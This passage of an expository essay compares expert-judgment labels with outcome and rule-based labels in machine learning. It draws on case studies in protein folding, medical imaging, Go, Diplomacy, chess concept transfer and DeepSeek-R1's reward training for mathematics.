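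| Model | Evolutionary information | Pair representation | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Aligned sequences | Yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | Language model | Yes | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold | Language model | No | 0.837 | 0.720 |

SimpleFold is well behind AlphaFold 2 on CASP14, but so is ESMFold, which has built-in geometry, so the lack of it may not be the main reason. SimpleFold does slightly better than ESMFold on one test and slightly worse on the other. However, the largest SimpleFold model trained on about nine million structures, and only about 160,000 of them (2%) came from experiments. ESMFold and AlphaFold 2, which also has built-in geometry, predicted the rest. Wang and colleagues also used a training penalty based on distances between atoms, which don't change when the protein is rotated.

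A network can therefore predict protein structures without built-in geometry. But nobody has shown that a general-purpose network could have matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy using only the experimental structures available in 2018, when AlphaFold 2's training data ended. Built-in geometry may matter most while true labels are scarce. Once a good model exists, it can generate millions of training examples for a simpler one.

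### Remaining failures

*CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* calls predicting the overall fold of single domains (the parts of a protein that fold on their own) "nearly solved". Entrants in that round did not miss any target's fold, although they still had trouble with irregular regions and with proteins that change shape when they bind to others. Proteins with few known relatives also remain difficult. *Boosting AlphaFold protein tertiary structure prediction through MSA engineering* reports that AlphaFold may fail to model these proteins well, and that its confidence scores can't reliably identify the best of several attempts.

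AlphaFold 3 has a similar difficulty with antibodies attached to their targets. Its top-ranked answers keep improving as researchers run it from more random starting points, up to 1,000, which suggests it finds good structures only occasionally. It also predicts a single static shape for proteins that move. Cereblon, for example, is open on its own and closed when a drug molecule is attached, but AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed shape in both cases.

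Experts can still improve on the software. On ten RNA structures from CASP15, AlphaFold 3 did not match the best entry made with help from human experts. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* also notes that expert intervention often produces better models.

At CASP17 in Rome in late 2026, a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin won several categories, including overall accuracy on single proteins. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that the team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and then chooses among the predicted structures. Like Foldit, it relies on a good way to recognise the best structure.

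### Which proteins people study

These models can be trained without human opinions about a protein's shape, but people decide which structures end up in the data. As with the chemists' choice of reactions, the labels can be correct and the sample still skewed. AlphaFold 2's training procedure partly allows for this by sampling each member of a large family of similar proteins less often. This keeps those families from dominating, but it can't supply structures that nobody has determined.

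Researchers may also alter a protein to make it easier to study. Gilski and colleagues changed three amino acids in the monkey virus enzyme, two to stop its molecules from sticking together and one to stop it from digesting itself. They added a drug-like molecule to make the enzyme pair up, which would have made the structure easier to solve, but the crystal contained neither that molecule nor properly formed pairs. The structure is accurate, but it describes a modified enzyme packed in a crystal. Jumper and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaFold 2 learns to predict the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, which isn't always the one a protein has in a living cell.

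The public data also leaves out much of what drug companies know. Inc. Russia reports that five companies further trained OpenFold3, an open counterpart to AlphaFold 3, on 20,167 private structures of proteins bound to drug-like and other small molecules. On 1,056 test structures, the share of highly accurate predictions rose from about a third to more than half. The Protein Data Bank has over 200,000 structures, but one participant estimated that only about 10,000 show proteins with drug-like molecules. The study has not been peer-reviewed, and independent researchers can't yet test the model.

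## Medical images: expert grades against what happened to the patient

Experts can read an X-ray, unlike a protein's sequence, and many models that interpret medical images learn from doctors' conclusions. But doctors often disagree. Sifar and Srivastava report that radiologists looking for pneumonia on chest X-rays have a kappa of around 0.4, similar to that of the Novartis chemists choosing between molecules.

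Instead of learning from doctors' judgments, a model can learn from outcome labels, such as a later heart attack or the pain a patient feels. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* recommends such labels on the grounds that a model trained on clinicians' assessments can't do better than the clinicians do now. This claim is too strong where clinicians' errors are random, since a model can average those out, but it holds for anything clinicians never record. The paper's main example is a 2021 study of knee X-rays by Pierson and colleagues.

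### Pain that the X-ray grade misses

Osteoarthritis, a disease that wears down the joints, affects the knees of about 10% of men and 13% of women over 60 in the United States. Radiologists grade its severity from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, using signs such as bone spurs and a narrowing gap between the bones. The grade is a poor guide to pain, since many people with a low grade are in pain and many with obvious damage feel little or none.

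The expert grade also explains little of why Black patients report more knee pain than other patients. Patients answered a questionnaire that scores each knee from 0 (the worst pain) to 100 (none), and Black patients scored 10.6 points lower on average. Their grades were also worse, but among patients with the same grade, the gap was still 9.7 points. One explanation is that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, for example from stress, which would favour psychological and social support. Another is that the grade misses damage inside the knee, which would favour physiotherapy, medication or surgery. This is plausible because researchers developed the grading scale decades ago in white British populations.

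To find out, the researchers trained a network to predict each knee's pain score from the X-ray alone. They had 36,369 observations of 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it, and they kept 1,295 of those people for testing. The network learned by reducing

(pain − predicted pain)² + λ Σⱼ (feature j − predicted feature j)².

The 19 features were ones that radiologists score on an X-ray, including the overall grade, and λ sets their weight. The experts' labels still helped shape the network's representation but no longer defined the right answer.

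The table shows how much of each gap in pain disappears when one compares patients with the same grade or the same network prediction.

| Patients compared | Gap in pain score | Explained by the grade | Explained by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 8% | 30% |

The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict the radiologists' grade, and it accounted for 87% of the variation in that grade. That is excellent by the usual standard, but the network could hardly have explained much more of the racial gap than the grade it copied. The first network explained more of the gap because it was trained on a different label.

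*Machine learning for healthcare that matters* overstates the result in describing the pain model as having eliminated racial disparities, since more than half of the gap remained. The network is also a weak predictor of any one person's pain, explaining 16% of the variation in pain scores, compared with 10% for the expert grade.

### What else the network could have learned

To test whether the network had only produced a finer version of the radiologists' grade, the researchers sorted its predictions into five levels, each with as many knees as the matching grade. These levels agreed with the radiologists' grades on only 49% of knees and still predicted pain better. The network's predictions were also related to pain just as strongly after the researchers controlled for 19 known signs of arthritis, so it was not just reweighting those signs.

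They then controlled for the clinic, age, body-mass index, past injuries, smoking and several other factors. These controls reduced the difference in reported pain associated with a one-point difference in predicted pain from 0.94 points to 0.77, so the factors explain some of the network's success but not most of it. When they trained the network on four of the study's five sites and tested it on the fifth, it explained 31% of the racial gap on average, against 7% for the grade.

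The network might be able to tell a patient's race from the X-ray. It could then predict more pain for Black patients whatever the cause, and would seem to explain the gap without having found anything wrong with their knees. But its predictions still tracked pain after the researchers controlled for race, income and education, and within each group it predicted pain better than the grade did. So the network did find something in the knee, but these checks don't establish how much of the 43% that accounts for.

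The researchers also trained a network on data with no Black patients, so it could not learn to associate their X-rays with more pain. It explained about 20% of the racial gap in pain, 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grade did. Networks trained on mixed groups of the same size explained 4.9 times as much as the grade. The researchers attribute the difference to the more diverse training data, which may well be right, since some kinds of damage could be rare among white patients. Some of the difference could also come from recognising race. On the most cautious reading, visible differences in the knee explain about a fifth of the gap.

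### Reported pain is also a judgment

The study replaced the radiologist's judgment with another human judgment, the patient's pain score, which depends on mood, memory and how the person uses a questionnaire. But the patient is answering a different question from the radiologist. Nobody is better placed than the patient to say whether a knee hurts, and relieving pain is a large part of what treatment is for.

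Unreliable pain scores also do limited harm, because day-to-day variation in people's answers is mostly random error and largely averages out. If one group uses the scale differently from another, the size of the gap between them changes, but the network can't predict that difference unless the image contains clues to the patient's group. This is another reason why it matters so much whether the network can recognize race from the image.

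The objection limits what we can say the network measures. It detects X-ray features associated with pain, which is not the same as measuring the severity of a disease. The features might not cause the pain either, since someone who avoids using a sore knee might lose bone as a result. Some evidence suggests that the network detects a real physical problem. Among patients with equal pain at the start, those the network predicted to have worse pain were more likely to be in severe pain later, and their X-ray grades also got slightly worse. But the researchers couldn't identify which features the network was detecting.

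This matters for surgery, because patients with higher grades are more likely to get a new knee. If surgeons used the network's predictions instead, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify would rise from 11% to 22%. The researchers call this analysis speculative. Nobody has shown that surgery would relieve the additional patients' pain.

### Signals that experts don't see

Other models have found information in medical images that specialists did not know was there. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. The labels were facts from the patients' records, so no eye specialist had to judge the photographs. The network distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.97 (0.5 is guessing), and its estimates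 of age were off by 3.3 years on average. Ophthalmologists do no better than chance at telling a patient's sex from such photographs, according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*.

The result varies with the patients. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, reached an AUC of only 0.80 for sex in a mixed population from an eye clinic. Part of the signal is also visible to people. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes a simple formula that reached about 0.78 in young adults using measurements such as the shape of the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) and the paths of the blood vessels. Women's discs are more oval on average, a difference specialists could have seen but had no reason to look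 for.

Poplin and colleagues trained a network on retinal photographs labeled by whether the patient had a heart attack or another major cardiovascular event within the next five years. Its AUC was 0.70, close to the 0.72 of a standard risk calculator. Only 150 people in the test group had such an event, so both figures are rough. Age alone had an AUC of 0.66, and since a network can estimate age from a retinal photograph, much of the prediction may come from age.

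Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, tested whether models could predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. On chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied none of the training images, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98. Radiologists widely believe that the task is almost impossible for people, but the study did not measure how well radiologists do.

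The researchers looked for a simple explanation. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, recorded diagnoses reached at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. The models could still predict race after the images were filtered until radiologists couldn't recognize them as X-rays. The researchers never found which features the models use. Disease may play a larger part than the other controls suggest, because a model trained on data with equal rates of disease in each group scored only 0.75.

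*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, even at other hospitals, but did much worse on race. Their success at predicting race seemed to come from other patient characteristics that differ between racial groups. We therefore can't safely assume that every kind of image reveals a patient's race.

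### When a hidden signal does harm

A network trained to reduce its error will use anything that predicts the label, including things that have nothing to do with the disease, which researchers call shortcuts. *SHORTKIT-ML* gives the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by putting a drain in the chest. If many training X-rays show patients who already have a drain, a network can score well by finding the drain. It will then miss the untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis. In another case, the identity of the scanner predicted with perfect accuracy which patients had a hip fracture.

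These mistakes can occur even when every label is correct. Early in the pandemic, many researchers trained models to detect COVID-19 using X-rays of infected patients from one collection and uninfected patients from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that most of these models' performance came from shortcuts, because any difference between the collections also separated infected from uninfected patients. Testing at another hospital may not expose the problem, because the same shortcut can work there too. Covering parts of the image can help reveal a shortcut, but *Mask of Truth* found that this check can also miss one, as it did for glaucoma.

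Race can serve as a shortcut in much the same way. Suppose 10% of patients in each of two groups have a disease, but doctors diagnose 80% of the cases in one group and 60% in the other. The recorded rates are then 8% and 6%. A network that can recognise the groups will fit the labels best by predicting a risk a quarter lower for patients in the second group, even when their lungs look identical to those of patients in the first. If it couldn't recognise the groups, it couldn't learn this difference from the images.

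Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, found that models consistently called patients from under-served groups healthy when they were ill. Gichoya and colleagues think the models may be using race as a shortcut, though this finding doesn't prove it. They also doubt that anyone could remove the information about race from the images, because it survived so much damage to them, and recommend testing every model separately on each group.

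### Patients whom nobody tested

Outcome labels also have gaps, because doctors often learn the truth only about the patients they decide to test. Economists call this the selective labels problem. Suppose 100 patients have medical records that look the same. A doctor notices that 40 of them are pale and sweating, which nobody writes down, and tests only those. Twelve of the 40 have a blocked artery, as do three of the 60 sent home. A model trained on the tested patients would estimate a 30% risk (12 of 40) for people with such records, when the true figure is 15% (15 of 100). Based on that estimate, the doctor would also appear to have wrongly sent home 60 high-risk patients.

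Mullainathan and Obermeyer, who also worked on the knee study, dealt with this in emergency medicine. In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), they trained a model to predict which patients would be found to have a blocked artery if doctors tested them for a heart attack. They could check the predictions directly for the patients who were tested. Doctors had tested many people whom the model rated as low risk, and those tests rarely led to useful treatment.

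The model's prediction can't replace the missing test results of untested patients, for the reason in the example. So Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at what happened to these patients over the following weeks. A death or a later diagnosis of a heart attack goes on record whether or not the first doctor ordered a test. Untested patients whom the model rated as high risk did go on to have such events.

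That still doesn't show that testing would have helped, since a doctor may have left a patient untested because he was too frail for treatment. To check, they used the fact that some emergency shifts test more patients than others. Patients don't choose when to fall ill, so similar people get tested at different rates. High-risk patients did better when they arrived during a shift that tested more, but low-risk patients did not. This comparison assumes that the shifts don't differ in other ways that affect survival.

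Doctors were therefore testing too many people, and the wrong ones. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors rely on too simple a picture of risk and give too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. A model trained to imitate doctors' decisions about whom to test would have learned the same errors.

Judges create the same gap when they jail defendants before trial, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, relied on New York's more or less random assignment of cases to judges, which means that strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was on record, and had an algorithm jail the riskiest until the jailing rate matched a stricter judge's. They then compared the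 results with that judge's. In a broader simulation, which needs stronger assumptions about the missing outcomes, the algorithm cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% at the same jailing rate, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more failures.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

An outcome label can be accurate and complete but still wrong for the purpose. American health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used example of this software, which predicted the cost of each patient's care on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

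Sicker patients usually cost more, but cost also depends on whether people get care. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one receives $10,000 of treatment in a year and the other receives $7,000 because they struggle to get appointments. A perfect model of cost would rank the second patient as less in need of help. Obermeyer and colleagues found this pattern on a large scale. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

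Testing the software on new patients would not have exposed the error, because it predicted cost well. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* compares this case with the knee study, in which researchers used an algorithm to reduce a disparity. Both models learned from something that had happened to the patients. But spending money, unlike relieving pain, is not a goal of treatment, and the programmers could not have learned that from any amount of data.

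### Trials with patients

The studies described so far used existing records. To find out whether a model improves care, researchers have to let doctors use it with some patients and not with others. Lin and colleagues (2024) did this in Taiwan with a model that uses electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to predict which patients are likely to die. In their randomised trial of about 16,000 hospital patients, doctors received a warning when the model rated a patient in one group as high risk. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in that group had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group.

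The largest recent results come from breast cancer screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, over 100,000 women had mammograms. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other, software determined how many radiologists should read each one and marked suspicious areas. The software had learned from biopsy-confirmed cancers. In results from 2025, screening with the software detected 29% more cancers and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists.

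Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. Counts of detected cancers also have a selective-labels problem, because only women whose mammograms look suspicious have a biopsy. The trial therefore counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings, whether or not the radiologists had noticed anything. In results published in 2026, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 cases against 93. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that the lighter workload didn't lead radiologists to miss many more cancers. The trial can't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the software as a whole, because no group of women was screened with a model trained on radiologists' opinions.

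## Go: learning from human games and learning from self-play

In the board game Go, the rules decide the winner as soon as a game ends, whereas in medicine it can take years to find out whether a judgment was right. A computer can also play millions of games of Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid. Each tries to surround more territory, and a player who completely surrounds a group of enemy stones captures it.

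The final result doesn't show which moves were good, though. A typical position allows about 250 moves and a game lasts about 150, so no computer can check every continuation. For a long time, the obvious guide to a good move was what a strong player would do.

### Starting from experts' moves

DeepMind first trained its program AlphaGo to imitate human players. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server, with the human player's move as the label. On new positions, the network predicted the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program from another group. Small gains in accuracy made AlphaGo much stronger.

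The network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves from won games more likely and those from lost games less likely. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the one that only imitated people.

AlphaGo also used a tree search, which explores possible continuations before each move. The search worked better when the network trained on human games suggested moves than when the stronger network trained by self-play did. Silver and colleagues suspect this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas self-play had trained the stronger network to pick a single best one. Human games were therefore still useful after self-play had produced a network that could beat the one trained on them. AlphaGo defeated the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles,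 4–1 in 2016.

### Search results as training targets

DeepMind (2017) then announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. Its network starts with random settings. Given a position, it returns a probability P for each move and a value v, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a training loop with five steps:

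1. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search hasn't evaluated.
2. The network evaluates that position, and the program updates the average value of every move along the line.
3. The program plays a move that the search visited often.
4. At the end of the game, the rules give the result z, which is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
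5. Training adjusts the network so that P moves closer to each move's share of the visits and v moves closer to z.

In the first step, each simulation chooses the move with the highest value of

Q + cP√(ΣN) / (1 + N),

where Q is the move's average value so far, N is its number of visits, ΣN is the total for all moves in that position and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network likes and the search has neglected. Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits. Move A has a probability of 0.5, 60 visits and an average value of 0.10, so its score is 0.10 + 0.5 × 10/61 ≈ 0.18. Move B has a probability of only 0.2, but with 20 visits and an average value of 0.15, it scores about 0.25. The next simulation therefore tries B.

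By the end, the search might have visited A 400 times, B 1,100 times and everything else 100 times. The new training target is then 25% for A and 69% for B, although the network originally preferred A. If π(a) is move a's share of the visits, training reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log P(a),

plus a small penalty on large weights. The network learns to guess what the search would have found, and a better network makes the next search stronger. The real results of the games keep this loop from drifting into agreement with itself.

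### The same network trained on human games

Silver and colleagues compared the two sources of training data by training a second network of the same design to predict the moves in human games. It predicted 54.3% of the moves in a separate set of professional games, compared with 49.0% for the self-trained network. But the self-trained player beat the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, predicted only 51.3% of the professionals' moves.

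In 2016, when every network in the comparison imitated people, better prediction of human moves made AlphaGo stronger. That relationship did not hold between an imitator and a player trained to win. An imitator can average out players' careless mistakes, as Goldberg's formulas did for psychologists, but it copies the misjudgments that players share.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human error. The self-trained network learned from 4.9 million games and had a whole distribution of search visits as its target for each position, while the imitator had only the move that someone played. Its training games also came from amateurs, so they don't represent the best human teaching. (The manuscript contradicts itself on which network better predicts the winners of professional games. The text names the human-trained one, but a table gives it the larger error, 0.207 compared with 0.177.)

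After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Self-play and changes to the network both contributed. In separate tests, a newer type of network raised AlphaGo's rating by over 600 points, and combining its two networks into one added about 600 more. A 200-point lead on this scale means about a 75% chance of winning. The table shows the ratings from a later tournament, which used the larger AlphaGo Zero.

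| Program | Trained on human games | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | At first | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, no search | No | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Master began with human games and continued with self-play. It beat top professionals 60–0 online, so learning from people first did not limit it to their level. AlphaGo Zero beat Master in 89 of 100 games, close to the 87% expected from their ratings. But Master also used hand-designed features, so the match can't show whether the human games themselves held it back.

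### Which human ideas survived

Go players study joseki, standard sequences of moves in the corners. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered at least five that are common in professional play, including the small avalanche and the knight's move pincer. After ten hours of training, it favoured a weak corner move, which it later dropped. After 47 hours, its most frequent sequence was the 3–3 invasion, also common among professionals, but it eventually preferred a variation previously unknown to people. The change doesn't prove the human version is bad, since a program may switch for a very small advantage.

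AlphaGo Zero also learned Go in a different order from people. Human beginners learn early about ladders, which are series of captures that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in training.

The same kind of overlap appears in chess. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, was trained without human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still found many strong correspondences between its representations and human chess concepts. When a program develops a human idea without learning from human games, the idea probably reflects something about the game and not just a habit that players pass on.

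### Beating the machine with a ring of stones

A program that learns from self-play can have blind spots too. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by training an opponent solely to beat it. Their first opponent got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers blocked that strategy and trained another opponent.

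The new attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough for it to play far beyond human strength. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

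The attacking program isn't a strong player, since it loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from its game records and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. Other people have used the attack against several more leading programs.

In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real self-play covers only some possible positions. If both sides misjudge rings, neither has a reason to build or attack one, so the training data will contain few examples. The chemists who ran nearly all their reactions at pH 8 left a similar gap in their data.

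Missing examples do not seem to be the whole problem, because adding them did not fix it. KataGo's developers began starting a small fraction of its training games from ring positions in December 2022, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against a defended version of KataGo.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three stronger or different defences. Each could still be beaten by a newly trained attacker:

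- **More ring positions.** A KataGo network from May 2024 had at least twice as much of this training, but a new ring attack beat it 56% of the time, even when it examined 65,536 positions per move.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** The researchers trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. A new attacker then won 81% of games at a lower search setting, after using less than 5% as much computing power as the defended program.
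- **A different type of network.** They replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, but it had the same weakness.

The defences made some attacks require more computation or work less reliably, but nobody had removed the weakness at the time of those tests. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. They point out that amateurs can easily learn to recognise the rings, while the programs failed to generalise from one shape of ring to another.

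Training on human games might not have solved the problem. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before their work, although many players had used KataGo since 2019. But once people had seen the attack, they could understand it and repeat it against other programs.

### Diplomacy, where other people matter

In the board game Diplomacy, human data can help even when the program has no such blind spot. Seven players each control a European power, write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. They often need each other's support to advance. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so each player has to infer the others' intentions from their moves.

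In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent for this version without human data. Its way of playing was incompatible with that of agents trained on human games. Agents of this kind also played badly with people.

The number of players explains much of the contrast with Go. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an optimal strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent. With seven players there is no such guarantee, and what works depends on what the others expect. Similarly, a driver can't work out which side of the road to use by studying cars. Driving on the left is safe if everyone does it, so a driver who learned only among copies of herself could adopt that rule, which would be dangerous in France.

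In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues therefore rewarded an agent for winning but penalised it for moving away from a model of human play. In simplified form, the probability of a move a becomes proportional to

h(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ),

where h(a) is the probability that a person would choose it, Q(a) is its expected score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose people choose one move six times as often as another, but the second has an expected score 0.1 higher. If λ is 0.1, the agent still prefers the popular move by about 2.2 to 1. If λ is 0.02, it prefers the better-scoring move by about 25 to 1.

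Two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, ranked first and third in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. The rules still determined the score, but which moves scored well depended partly on people's conventions, so a model of human play provided information about the task itself.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether top chess players could learn ideas from AlphaZero that people didn't already have.

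They first compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it rejected. For each comparison, they looked for a direction v in the network's representation that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's internal descriptions of the positions in the preferred and rejected lines. Each such direction was a candidate concept. They kept it only if examples of it helped an earlier version of AlphaZero solve new positions, and if AlphaZero's games captured it better than human games did. The first test removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the second removed 27.1% of the rest.

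Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
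| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters improved from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose a natural move that developed a bishop. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a weakness near the enemy king, which allowed it to sacrifice the queen for a long-term advantage. The grandmasters described some of the ideas as new and even "not natural".

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but those counts imply a standard error of at least 0.32, so the gain is less certain than reported. No comparison group attempted both sets of puzzles without seeing the solutions. The second set may have been easier or, as the researchers acknowledge, the players may just have learned to look for strange moves.

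The study still suggests that people can correct how they see a problem, at least when they are world-class experts and a much stronger player can show them examples. It didn't test whether the grandmasters remembered the ideas later or won more games by using them.

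## Mathematical reasoning: worked solutions against checkable answers

When a maths problem has a numerical answer and someone has recorded it, a program can score a model's answer about as easily as a game of Go. The program gives a checkable reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Developers have more often taught language models mathematics by training them to imitate worked solutions. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that got much better at mathematics in a training stage that used only checkable rewards, without worked solutions.

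### Why DeepSeek left out the worked solutions

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, argue that a model that copies human reasoning can't do better than its examples and won't explore routes that people don't take. The first claim is too strong, since Goldberg's formulas beat the psychologists they imitated. More specifically, they object that human solutions leave out much of the work. A textbook shows the argument that succeeded but not the false starts or the checking. A model trained to reproduce such solutions gets little practice at noticing its own mistakes.

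### Scoring answers against each other

Training began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a large model that had only learned to continue text. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question (DeepSeek used 16).
2. A program scores them. For maths, it compares the final answer with the recorded one. For code, it runs the answer on test cases.
3. The program compares each score with the average for the group.
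4. Training makes the text of the above-average answers more likely and the text of the others less likely.

The third step uses the relative advantage of each answer,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation,

where rᵢ is the answer's score, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Suppose the model writes four answers and one is right. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.43 ≈ −0.58. If three of the four were right, each would get only 0.58, so a rare success counts for more than a routine one. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

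DeepSeek also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning in a marked section, but did not score the content of that reasoning. The full method limits how much one update can change the model, and penalises the model for differing too much from a recent version of itself.

Guo and colleagues tested the model during training on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a guess is rarely right. Its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised this to 86.7%, which suggests that many of the remaining errors were random. The model's answers also grew longer and began to include checks and alternative approaches. Training took 10,400 updates and used about 5.3 million answers, far more than people could have marked.

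### Readable reasoning

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, though neither problem makes an answer wrong. DeepSeek therefore trained the released model, DeepSeek-R1, on a few thousand readable examples before using rewards. Guo and colleagues describe the motive as "primarily product-driven".

R1-Zero, rather than human mathematicians, generated the solutions in these examples, and a program kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a second model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results.

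DeepSeek also added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. On an English question, a solution with 90 English words out of 100 would earn 0.9. The reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it.

The table tracks R1 through its training. The last column shows how often an automated judge preferred R1's answers to a comparison model's.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | Following instructions | Preferred answers |
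|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| R1 after the readable examples | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| After rewards for correct answers | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| After about 800,000 more examples | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| Finished R1 | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

R1's final lead over R1-Zero on the AIME was about half a problem out of 30. R1-Zero did better on a Chinese olympiad (88.1% against 78.8%) and on graduate-level science questions (75.8% against 71.5%), while R1 was far stronger in programming contests. The readable examples were therefore not necessary for high accuracy in mathematics, and it is unclear whether they helped or hurt it. They did make the model more pleasant to use, and human opinion is the right way to judge that.

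### How much came from human text

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from nothing, R1-Zero started from a base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages and e-books, including a great deal of mathematics and code. Some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned indirectly from those models too. People had also written most of the maths questions and recorded their answers.

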